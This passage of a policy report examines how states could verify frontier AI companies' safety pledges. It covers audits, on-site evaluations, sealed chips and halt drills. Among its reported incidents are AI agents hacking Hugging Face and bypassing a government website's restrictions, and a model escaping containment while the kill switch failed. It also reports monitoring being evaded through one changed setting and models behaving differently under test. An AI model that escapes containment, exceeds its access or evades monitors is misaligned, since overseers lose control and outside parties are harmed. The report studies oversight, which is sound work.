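| The company has published a safety framework | Yes, by February 2025 | Yes, its policies for managing risk | No, only a timetable for controls | No, only non-sensitive findings |
| It tested the model before release | Yes | Yes | Monitoring, with no test before release | Outside testing "where appropriate" |
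| It has secured the model weights | Promises to invest in security | Promises to invest in security | Not among the four layers | Not mentioned |
| It reports incidents | General sharing of information | "Work towards" reporting | Not among the four layers | General promise, no deadline |
| It stops work at a stated threshold | Yes, at its own threshold | No | No | A means of stopping, but no threshold |

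The first statement is the easiest to check, because anyone can see whether a company has published a framework on its website. It is also the least informative, because a company can publish a framework without following it, just as a state can pass a bribery law without enforcing it.

The second depends on what counts as release. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025, labelled it experimental, and published its first safety document on the model some weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, but Google said it was keeping them. Defining release as the first day outsiders could use a model would have resolved at least part of the dispute.

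Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are valuable because anyone who copies them can run the model. In Seoul, the companies promised to invest in protecting unreleased weights, but a company can invest heavily and still have them stolen. To judge the protection itself rather than the spending, a reviewer would need an agreed standard, such as resistance to a well-funded criminal group, but none of the four texts sets one.

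Reporting incidents requires an agreed definition of an incident and a deadline. The Paris signatories only "recognize the value of" strengthening existing arrangements. The US government moved faster, and in October its new AI task force told developers to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026), citing a State Department spokesman, reports that an Anthropic model prompted this by submitting visa applications during testing.

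Anthropic had already reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had reported incidents of their own. These disclosures are useful, but a reviewer can't tell from them how many incidents occurred in total.

The promise to stop matters most if a model turns out to be dangerous, but it is weakened because each company chooses its own thresholds and can change them. For example, OpenAI's framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. A reviewer could still check whether a company followed the version of its framework in force at the time, but the company would pass even if it had raised a threshold a week before its model would have crossed it.

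### Words that leave nothing to check

In Paris, developers promised to support independent evaluation of their models "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the same clause adds "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". These qualifiers make it hard to think of any conduct that would clearly break the promise. A company that has never let in an outside evaluator, for example, could refuse one and argue that it was following existing practice.

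The Seoul text also attaches "as appropriate" to outside evaluations and to sharing details with governments. Companies may withhold information from the public if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. Some exception of this kind is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a model helps build a weapon would be dangerous, but it is a problem that the company decides when the exception applies.

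The White House accord has a different weakness because each company sets the standard it is audited against. The Free Press Journal's *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) quotes the wording on auditors, who are to judge whether a company's controls are "operating as intended". If a company planned to test for biological weapons once a year and did so, the auditor could approve even though the model changed every month. FATF's assessors apply FATF's standard, so they can fail a country whose laws work exactly as its government intended. The six companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which would help, but for now each has to write its own.

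The December and January deadlines are easy to check. For example, each company must have hired an auditor by 31 December. But the deadlines test only formal compliance, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, point out that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had already promised them. Full compliance in January could therefore reflect a large selection effect and overstate what the accord changed.

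### Most of the promises come from companies

In state peer review, a government answers for its own obligations. Companies made the main frontier AI pledges, and no government has promised other governments that it will make companies keep them. The OECD bribery convention deals with a similar gap by requiring states to prosecute their own companies for bribery, so its reviewers look at how governments enforce the ban.

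Reviewers of AI pledges would have to examine oversight in much the same way. They could ask whether a government has a law that requires developers to keep their promises, whether any agency has the staff and access to check, and what that agency did when a company broke one. Without such a law, an official could truthfully reply that the government was not responsible for the company's promise.

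Reviewers could assess a little more under the Paris declaration, because governments made some promises of their own. They committed to offer confidential channels for whistleblowers, which is easy to check. Signatories also committed to ensure compliance with safety standards that national authorities have "established or recognized", but a country with no authority and no standards has nothing to enforce.

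The problem is worse because only three of the nine companies that signed in Paris (Cohere, Mistral and Synthesia) have their headquarters in a country that also signed. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI are based in the United States, which did not sign. The nine governments could review one another's oversight thoroughly and still learn little about how the United States oversees the developers of some of the strongest models.

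Trump suggested another answer, that the companies are "really going to be policing each other". AI developers have much the same reason to try this as the nuclear utilities in INPO had, since one company's accident could lead to restrictions on all of them. But INPO had the backing of a federal regulator, the NRC. AI developers also compete directly, whereas the utilities mostly did not compete for the same customers, and a rival who reads another company's test results may learn how to build a better model.

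### Laws that turn pledges into duties

The European Union's AI Act, one of two laws that already require much of what companies promised in Seoul, has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains in detail how to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but the duties in the Act apply either way. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

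California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that use a very large amount of computing power and earn more than $500 million a year. These companies decide most of what goes into their safety frameworks, including where to set thresholds, but they must publish the frameworks and are breaking the law if they don't follow them.

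| Statement | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Published framework | Goes to the Commission; the public may see a summary | Published in full, apart from permitted redactions |
| Tests before release | Required | Summary of the risk assessment due by the time of release |
| Secured weights | Required | The framework must describe the protection of unreleased weights |
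| Reported incidents | Required, with deadlines that depend on the harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Stopping at a threshold | Under the code, work proceeds only if the company finds the risk acceptable | Only as far as the company's own framework promises it |

The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which such a company earns in under half an hour. Publicity and the risk of lawsuits may matter more in California than the fine.

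Both laws also make it harder to decide whom to review. In the EU, the Commission supervises general-purpose models, so reviewers who wanted to know how France oversees Mistral would have to visit Brussels as well as Paris. In the United States, reviewers would question the federal government about a law that California wrote and enforces. According to Pillsbury, a law firm, New York has also legislated on frontier models, and a bipartisan draft in Congress would temporarily override certain state AI laws. The best American standard could therefore be suspended between one review and the next.

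At the federal level there is much less to examine. An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary arrangement between the government and developers. As Crowell explains in *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*, it requires no licence or safety testing and gives the government no power to stop a launch. The administration reportedly finished the framework in August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, also describes rules that outsiders can't read. Foreign reviewers can hardly judge the government against a framework they haven't seen.

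In June, however, the US government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models from public access. That step was more drastic than anything in the pledges and wasn't based on them. It suggests that the government can act when it wants to, which is different from having a system of oversight that peer states could assess.

Courts may enforce some promises before any reviewer does. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball found no announced means of enforcing the White House accord. But Duball describes a class action against OpenAI over its AI agents' hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The plaintiffs rely on a California computer crime law and argue that OpenAI can't use the agents' autonomy as a defense.

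### How well companies have kept earlier pledges

There is better evidence on an earlier set of American pledges than on the White House accord or the Paris declaration, which are too recent to assess. In July 2023 seven companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, and eight more followed that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple joined in 2024.

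Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into specific criteria and scored all 16 companies on what they had disclosed. The average score was just over half, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent. Companies did worst on the commitment to protect model weights, averaging 17 per cent. Eleven scored zero on it, so the other five averaged about 54 per cent.

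A zero here means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence of the protection they were looking for. The company may still have protected its weights, since companies have good reasons not to describe their defences in detail. The score measures both what a company does and what it discloses, and for weight security the two may differ greatly.

The Seoul promise to publish a framework is simpler to score. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) examines 12 frameworks published after the summit, all by Seoul signatories. Ten months after the deadline, eight of the 20 signatories had no framework in the study. Some of the eight may no longer develop frontier models, but this commitment was among the easiest in the text to keep.

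Stelling and colleagues then graded the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where accidents can kill people. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached 52 per cent. Most of the frameworks did not quantify the risk the company would tolerate or identify the capabilities that would make it pause development. The second omission is directly relevant to the promise companies made in Seoul to define intolerable risks and say what they would do about them.

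The criteria go well beyond what the companies had agreed to, so these low scores don't measure broken promises. They do suggest that a company can satisfy the Seoul text with a document that commits it to very little. The Future of Life Institute's winter 2025 AI Safety Index shouldn't be read as a measure of broken promises either. The institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, had independent experts grade eight companies on a range of safety practices, and the best grade was a C+, for Anthropic and OpenAI.

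All three exercises rely mainly on what companies say about themselves, which limits what they can reveal. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI staff raised concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face hack, and that the company ignored them. Those warnings were in internal emails, so a score based on public documents would have missed them.

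## What reviewers could verify without access to model weights

Reviewers could check more of the pledges if they had more access than Wang, Stelling and their colleagues did, but a developer that keeps its weights private is very unlikely to give those weights to foreign officials. Reviewers would have to rely on lesser kinds of access, each of which leaves a company some room to mislead them.

### Why companies and governments guard weights

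Training a frontier model takes enormous computing power and rare expertise, but copying one takes neither. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Whoever has the copy can run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring, or retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests, and the developer cannot get the copy back.

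Governments worry that a hostile state or a criminal group could steal a model that is good at hacking or designing weapons. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the American think tank CSIS, finds that nearly all the state and international frameworks it examined require security measures such as protecting weights from unauthorised access. Copying the weights for a review would weaken the protection the review was supposed to check. This problem doesn't arise with developers such as DeepSeek that publish their weights, since reviewers can download them and test them on their own machines.

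Access that stops short of the weights carries risks too. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) points out that people can use ordinary queries to work out features of a model, recover some of its training data, or train a cheaper model on its answers. Remote access to a model's inner workings is more dangerous. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) warns that an attacker who stole a remote reviewer's login might be able to extract the weights, switch off safety controls or insert a hidden backdoor. It therefore favours bringing reviewers to the company's offices.

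### Documents and staff interviews

Reviewers can start with the company's safety framework, its test reports and the minutes of the meetings that approved a release. These documents show what the company promised, who was responsible, and whether its accounts are consistent. Companies may soon produce more of them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a full evidence-based argument about the risks, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration for now.

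A company can also write a document after the event, leave out a bad result, or describe a procedure that nobody follows. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test or enough detail to tell whether the company softened or withheld a negative finding.

Backdating is the easiest of these tricks to prevent. On the day a company adopts a document, it can give reviewers the document's cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. The reviewers learn nothing about the contents until they see the document, and can then confirm that it is the original. If a company raised one of its danger thresholds a week before a launch, reviewers could tell from the fingerprints when the text changed.

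Outside experts have already reviewed some safety reports. In October 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. METR read a fuller version than the public did and agreed that the risk was very low. METR could judge whether the conclusion followed from the evidence, but most of the evidence came from Anthropic.

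Interviews help reviewers check whether written procedures are followed. If reviewers separately ask three engineers who has the authority to stop a training run and get three different answers, the written procedure is probably not in use. Charnock and colleagues add that employees may tell reviewers about concerns they have never raised with management. But managers can coach their staff, and people who fear for their jobs may say nothing.

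The company may also control what reviewers do with the answers. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models covertly work against their developers, has agreed not to publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. The rule keeps rumours out of the report, but it also gives OpenAI some control over the evidence most likely to embarrass it.

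### Questioning the model from outside

With black-box access, reviewers send a model questions or tasks and read its responses. This is enough to prove that a model has a dangerous ability, for example if it writes a working attack on a piece of software, but proving that a model lacks an ability is much harder.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) gives several reasons why testing a released product may not show what the underlying model can do. The product's filters can hide some of the model's capabilities. Companies limit how many queries a user can send, which may leave testers with too few results for a statistical conclusion. And since no sample can cover everything a user might type, the result depends heavily on how skilfully the testers phrase their requests.

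The limit on queries matters most for rare failures. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in one out of every 10,000 relevant conversations. Reviewers who run 1,000 of these conversations have about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it even once. They would need to run about 30,000 to raise the chance to 95 per cent, while a popular product might have that many relevant conversations in a day.

Models may also behave differently in a test than in ordinary use.

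*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) discusses an argument by the researcher Luca Righetti that seems to make testing more useful. He argues that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect. A model that passes is not necessarily dangerous, because answering biology questions is much easier than helping a novice build a weapon. But failure suggests safety only if the testers got the model's best performance, and they may not have if its filters were on and they had little time to refine their prompts.

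Reviewers also have to trust that the answers come from the right model. Goyal and colleagues tested how easily an auditor could tell when a developer had answered a query with the model's response to a different input. They built 1,500 small models and trained a separate program to spot the substitutions. Detection depended on access to the models' inner workings, and extra queries could not make up for lacking it. The result may not carry over to frontier models, which are vastly larger. A developer willing to swap the answers might also falsify the readings of the inner workings, unless reviewers could confirm where those readings came from.

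More access helped with some tasks more than others. To measure whether a model treated two groups of people differently, auditors gained more from extra queries and computing power than from seeing inside the model. To detect lies by four large language models, they needed to see only the internal layer nearest the output, and deeper access added little. Goyal and colleagues also cite an exercise in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective. A team with the weights and training data found the objective, but a team limited to outside queries did not.

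Reviewers can cheaply check whether a company has given them the same model it sells by opening ordinary customer accounts under other names and comparing the answers with those from the official test account. They can't do this with a model that only the company's staff can use, and several recent incidents began with such models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of the final version shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face hack, which arose much earlier in development.

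### What government institutes have tested

Britain, the United States, Japan and several other countries have set up government institutes to test AI models. In late 2024 the British and American institutes published joint results for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which the companies had let them test before release. The institutes had limited time and depended on the companies' cooperation. The American institute did not need DeepSeek's cooperation to test its models in 2025, because DeepSeek had already published the weights.

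Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's statement that such tests can't yet provide "confident assurances that a particular system is 'safe'". Small changes to a prompt can alter a score considerably, and nobody can anticipate every way a model might cause harm.

The institutes have a more modest use in checking pledges, however. If a company promised to let outsiders test a model before release, the institute can confirm that the test took place, when it began and what the company allowed. Reviewers would then have a source outside the company. Scholefield and colleagues want a treaty that goes much further. Under it, a network of institutes would audit models, security and management, and could halt development if the risks were unacceptable.

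### Logs and computing records

The company's systems record a great deal about how its models behave. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) lists what an investigator may have without the weights, including the instructions given to a model, its answers, and a record of each outside tool an AI agent used. Reviewers can use these records to reconstruct an incident minute by minute and compare it with the company's public account.

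*AI Forensics* calls access to logs "grey-box" access, but *Expanding External Access* uses the same term for a partial view of the model's internal calculations. If an agreement promises reviewers grey-box access without defining it, they could get either the logs or some of the internal calculations. An agreement that lists the records by name would be safer.

Logs can be wrong even when nobody has tampered with them. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Charnock and colleagues report that changing a single setting caused the system to misclassify the agents' activity, making anyone much less likely to check that activity. METR considered the flaw very hard to notice without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure. A reviewer who had received only the monitoring reports would not have noticed anything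 wrong.

Computing records show which chips ran which job, and for how long. They could reveal that a training run continued after the date a company said it had stopped. They are less useful for establishing a job's purpose, because the same chips can train a model, test it or serve customers, and the company itself labels the jobs.

Reviewers therefore need other evidence to check the records against. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Christina Krawec (2026) compares 24 of the IAEA's nuclear safeguards tools with possible equivalents for AI, and considers this kind of cross-checking the main strength of the nuclear system. According to the paper, the agency supplements its inspections with other sources, such as trade data and news reports. For an AI company, reviewers could compare the job records with electricity bills, chip purchases and interviews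 with engineers. Falsifying one of these is fairly easy, but making them all agree would require many people to cooperate, including some outside the company.

### Working inside the company

On-site reviewers can examine the live systems. A company can build a copy of its systems for remote reviewers, but they would struggle to confirm that it matches the real ones, which change constantly. Until 2026, hardly any outsiders had reviewed a frontier developer on site. The reviews completed or announced since then differ considerably in what the company allowed.

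| Reviewers and company | Staff and time | What they could examine | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March 2026 | One person, three weeks | Part of the monitoring of internal AI agents | Narrow scope, as a first trial |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July and August 2026 | Three people, six days | Transcripts of the agents behind the Hugging Face hack | Seven agreed questions; no queries to the main model; OpenAI could remove non-public information |
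| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Six people, four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff | OpenAI can ask for redactions; limits on using what staff say |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | Six weeks | A handful of models, selected internal tests, safety case documents | No publication of results on internal-only models; OpenAI decides on further requests |

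In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had so much material and so little time that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which often made mistakes. But they could question OpenAI's staff about how the company had compiled the data, and they asked for a fuller set of transcripts when the first was inadequate. Remote reviewers can make such requests too, but a company can more easily share sensitive material in a room it controls.

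Access has widened since then. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that Anthropic gave METR employee-level access to its internal systems in October for safety reviews. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of reviewers but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also says that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

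A company can still steer on-site reviewers by choosing which systems they see and which requests to refuse. Transluce will partly remedy this by publishing what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. Apollo has secured a similar right, which *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes as essential. If a company refused every request about one system, readers would know where the review was weakest, although the refusals wouldn't prove that the company had something to hide.

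The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to work around. These are often a company's most capable models, and the public would learn nothing about them. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, so people outside management will read them, but a foreign government would not see them.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers a useful method for checking pledges, in which the developer states its safety claims and reviewers try to prove each one true or false. One of the four claims at OpenAI is that models have not tried to subvert their controls during internal use, which is much easier to test than a general promise to behave responsibly. But if the developer alone chooses the claims, the method has the same weakness as the White House accord.

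On-site work also protects the weights better than remote access does. Reviewers can use the company's computers, leave their phones outside and have their notes checked before they go. Inspectors from the European Central Bank already work in lockable rooms inside banks, with read-only access to the banks' systems, and the IAEA's security missions accept comparable restrictions. Reviewers will still learn ideas that would interest a competitor, so Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period before reviewers can join a rival company.

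### Testing in a sealed computing environment

A trusted execution environment could let reviewers test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. The environment is a protected area of a computer chip that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The company loads its weights in encrypted form, and the reviewers load their test questions, which they keep private so that nobody can train the model to pass. The chip runs the test and releases only the score.

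The chip can also sign a statement that identifies the software it ran and includes a fingerprint of the weights. If the model that customers or employees use runs on similar chips, reviewers can compare its fingerprint with that of the tested model. A match shows that the company tested the same model it deployed, which neither documents nor outside queries can prove.

Developers often adjust their models, however, and even the smallest change produces a new fingerprint. Reviewers would know that the model had changed but not whether the change mattered. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests a tamper-proof record of every version, which might at least limit how much a model could change between the test and widespread use.

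The same work describes the method as nearly solved in theory for basic tests, but warns that existing chips may not be secure enough for checks between states. A company or government that owns the machines has plenty of time and physical access to attack them, and could forge the statement if it extracted the chip's signing key. A flaw in the chip could also expose the developer's weights to the reviewers.

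Zero-knowledge proofs are a mathematical technique that lets a company prove it ran a particular calculation without revealing the data or requiring reviewers to trust the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) found that, as of early 2025, the proofs still required enormous amounts of extra computing and did not hide the model's design. Sealed chips looked more promising for international agreements.

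### Witnessing a halt drill

A company's claim that it can stop a model is one of the few safety claims that outsiders can check by watching. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI repeated the figure on 18 November 2026 in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Control Room stops a job. The monitoring system sends Control Room the job's ID. The next time the job asks a model for output, the software checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it doesn't. The job does not stop immediately because the software keeps a temporary copy of earlier permissions. If Control Room fails or somebody tampers with it, the software refuses all requests by default.

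Without seeing any weights, reviewers could test whether OpenAI can stop a running job. They would arrive unannounced, pick a running job at random, order it stopped and time how long output continued. They would then watch in case the job restarted under another number. In a separate test, they could ask OpenAI to switch off Control Room for a few jobs and check whether those jobs stopped too.

One successful drill would show that the system can work, but reviewers would need several to show that it is reliable. Even a system that fails one time in seven would pass 20 drills in a row about 5 per cent of the time. Since each drill takes only minutes, reviewers could run many more than 20.

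The drill should also begin before the order to stop, because the 35 seconds are counted only from when somebody decides to intervene. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model escaped its restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

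OpenAI announced Control Room after this incident, so the failure is weak evidence of how well the new system works. But even if a stop had taken effect 35 seconds after the acknowledgement, the model could have spent more than 18 minutes outside its restrictions. A drill that began with a staged escape would measure the whole interval from escape to stop, including the time people took to react.

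The drill does not cover everything. In November the system covered all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and the company was extending it to other research. OpenAI's customer services have a separate shutdown procedure. Cutting off a model's output also doesn't undo what an agent has already done, and it may not stop a program the agent has started on somebody else's computer.

### Sampling from a list that may be incomplete

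Reviewers can't examine every use of every model, so they would have to take samples. Suppose a company has put models to use internally 200 times, each time promising to run safety tests first, and skipped the tests in 10 cases. The reviewers draw 45 of the 200 at random and ask for the test records. They miss the problem only if all 45 come from the 190 that the company did test. If C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, the chance of finding at least one untested deployment is:

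1 − C(190, 45) / C(200, 45) ≈ 0.93

The reviewers would then have about a 93 per cent chance of catching the company while checking less than a quarter of the cases. If the company had skipped the tests only once, the chance would fall to 45 in 200, or 22.5 per cent. That one untested deployment could be the dangerous one, so reviewers should check every deployment of the most capable models and sample only the rest.

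The calculation also depends on the list being complete. If the company leaves the 10 untested deployments off it, the reviewers draw from the 190 tested ones and find nothing wrong, however many they check. The omission could be accidental, for example if a research team starts using a model without telling whoever keeps the list.

States must give the IAEA an itemised inventory of the nuclear material at each facility, which the agency compares with earlier records to see whether any is missing. Krawec suggests that AI developers could file a similar confidential inventory of the hardware in each data centre.

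Reviewers could then try to account for all the computing. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If the listed jobs, idle time and repairs add up to 6.9 million, the company has to explain the other 300,000. This check would expose a large training run left off the list. It would probably miss a small deployment on eight chips, which uses 5,760 chip-hours in a month, less than 0.1 per cent of the total.

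For small deployments, reviewers could sample in the opposite direction, choosing chips and times at random, asking what was running, and looking for each job on the company's list. A job that isn't there proves that the list is incomplete. The permission system behind Control Room might provide a better list, because a job can't get output without that system, whereas a list compiled for a review depends on people reporting their work. Neither method would reveal a model running in a data centre the reviewers didn't know about.

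Krawec rates the hardware inventory the least feasible of the three tools she examines closely, because it requires an international body with the power to demand it. She considers a public database of AI releases, incidents and chip shipments the most feasible, since researchers could build one without anyone's consent. The database would be incomplete, but it could reveal a data centre or an incident that a company had not reported.

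### Which pledges reviewers could verify

The verdicts below assume that a company may cut corners or hide an embarrassing fact but does not forge its records on a large scale. Current methods can't rule out forgery. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI audits, and auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. They think the top two levels are not yet feasible and that the lowest matches the best current practice.

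| Pledge | Evidence needed | Verdict | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company has published a safety framework | Public documents, with fingerprints of each version | Verifiable | Whether staff follow it |
| It tested each model before public release | Dated test records; some tests repeated on the released model | Verifiable | Whether the tests could have found the danger |
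| It tested each model before internal use | Job records, random samples and on-site access | Partly | Whether the list of models and uses is complete |
| It protects its weights as it claims | On-site checks, interviews and staged break-ins | Partly | Whether the protection would stop a more capable attacker |
| Nobody has stolen its weights | No available evidence is sufficient | Not verifiable | Whether a thief left no trace |
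| It reports incidents | Alert logs, interviews and accounts from victims | Partly | How many incidents nobody noticed |
| It can stop a running job | Repeated, unannounced drills | Verifiable | Whether jobs outside the system would stop too |
| It will stop work at its own danger threshold | Records of past decisions | Not verifiable in advance | What managers would do under commercial pressure |

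Reviewers can verify a commitment to test models before public release more easily than a commitment to test them before internal use, mainly because everyone can see which models a company has released. They can ask for a test record for each one and repeat a few of the tests. If the new scores differ widely from the reported ones, the company has to explain why. The review can establish only whether the company ran the tests it promised, since nobody yet knows how to design tests that would find every danger.

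Reviewers could test weight security by hiring specialists to attempt a break-in under agreed rules, and they would learn more from this than from a list of security measures. A successful break-in would prove that the protection is inadequate. If the attempt fails, reviewers learn only that this team didn't succeed in the time it had.

Checking incident reports means examining legal definitions as well as evidence. Goyal and colleagues point out that the Hugging Face hack did not trigger mandatory reporting in California, because the state's law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. A company could therefore comply fully with the law and still not report one of the year's best-known AI incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, supports the California law's combination of company disclosure and government verification.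 But it concludes that the state must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and needs more capacity for independent testing.

Reviewers could also check how quickly companies report incidents. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government website with health statistics, and TechSpot reports that the authorities learned of it only in September. With access to the alert logs, reviewers could establish when the company first knew, which would affect what they recommend. It may have known since June and reported late, or its monitoring may have missed the breach for about three months.

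The promise to stop at a threshold is the hardest to verify, because it concerns a decision that most companies haven't yet had to make. Reviewers can confirm that the threshold exists, that the company runs the tests meant to detect it, and that the stop mechanism works. They can also look at earlier choices, such as OpenAI's decision to pause the training of its most capable models after the September escape. That pause is some evidence that the company will accept a delay when something has visibly gone wrong. It is weaker evidence of what the company would do if a test score crossed the threshold, nothing had yet gone wrong, and a competitor was about to release a better model.

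## How a state peer review of AI safety could be built, and the objections to it

Existing proposals differ on whether an international body should examine AI companies or the governments that oversee them, and on what should happen after a bad result.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) contains the most detailed proposal. States would create an International AI Organization to certify jurisdictions, meaning countries with their own AI laws and regulators. The organisation would check whether a country had adopted minimum standards and could enforce them, while the country's own regulator would deal with the companies. The scheme would exclude military and intelligence systems.

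A standard might, for example, require each country to license data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, companies that train models using more than a set amount of computing power, and the training and release of those models. A data centre would then break the law if it rented computing power to an unlicensed company.

Member states would enforce certification by banning imports of goods that use AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. In the strictest version, a country would have to write these trade restrictions into its own law before the organisation would certify it. Governments usually prefer to leave punishing an offender to others, but under this rule a government would have to change its law to avoid taking part. Trager and colleagues accept that this also makes the scheme fragile, because the departure of one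 large market could lead others to drop their restrictions too.

Most parts of the design come from FATF, shipping, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that audits how states oversee their airlines and airports.

| Part of the proposal | What it borrows from FATF | What it borrows from civil aviation |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews countries, not companies | Mutual evaluations of countries | ICAO audits of each state's oversight system |
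| Checks enforcement as well as laws | Grades for 11 practical outcomes | Checks on whether a state can supervise its own industry |
| Makes the result known | The grey and black lists | ICAO's published compliance levels |
| Restricts trade after a bad result | Lists that others may act on | National bans on airlines from countries with weak oversight |
| Helps countries that fall short | – | Foreign experts who train the country's officials |
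| Lets powerful states run their own checks | – | The American aviation regulator's separate assessments |

Aviation is a better model for the penalty than FATF's grey list. If the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) finds that a country doesn't oversee its airlines to ICAO's standards, it can ban those airlines from the United States, so ICAO needs no power to punish. The ban also doesn't depend on how private companies react. The grey list's effect depends on banks avoiding the listed countries, and researchers still dispute whether they do.

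But an airline needs permission to land, while a company can offer an AI model over the internet from almost anywhere. Goods made using AI would be harder still to control, because a customs officer can't tell whether a washing machine's designers wrote its software with a model from an uncertified country. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical products.

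A larger problem is that the threat of exclusion would be least credible against the countries most important to frontier AI. If the organisation refused to certify the United States because no federal law requires tests before release, members would have to ban goods made with American AI, probably including much of what their own companies use. By contrast, the FAA can ban a small country's airlines with little effect on American travellers.

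Trager and colleagues point to the record of the older regimes. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, even though airlines carried thousands of times as many passengers. Aircraft also became much safer in that time, so the fall can't all be due to ICAO. The share of countries complying with FATF's Recommendations rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022, but this measures whether countries have the required laws and rules, not how well they work.

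### A forum under the G20

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, doubts that governments would ratify a treaty on AI. Its paper *The Forum on AI Risk and Resilience (FAIRR)* instead proposes a forum under the G20, the group of major economies that includes China. The forum would agree on rules that national regulators could adopt. Peers would then review those regulators, as they do in FATF and in the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation. SCSP expects businesses to withdraw from countries with bad results or invest less in them.

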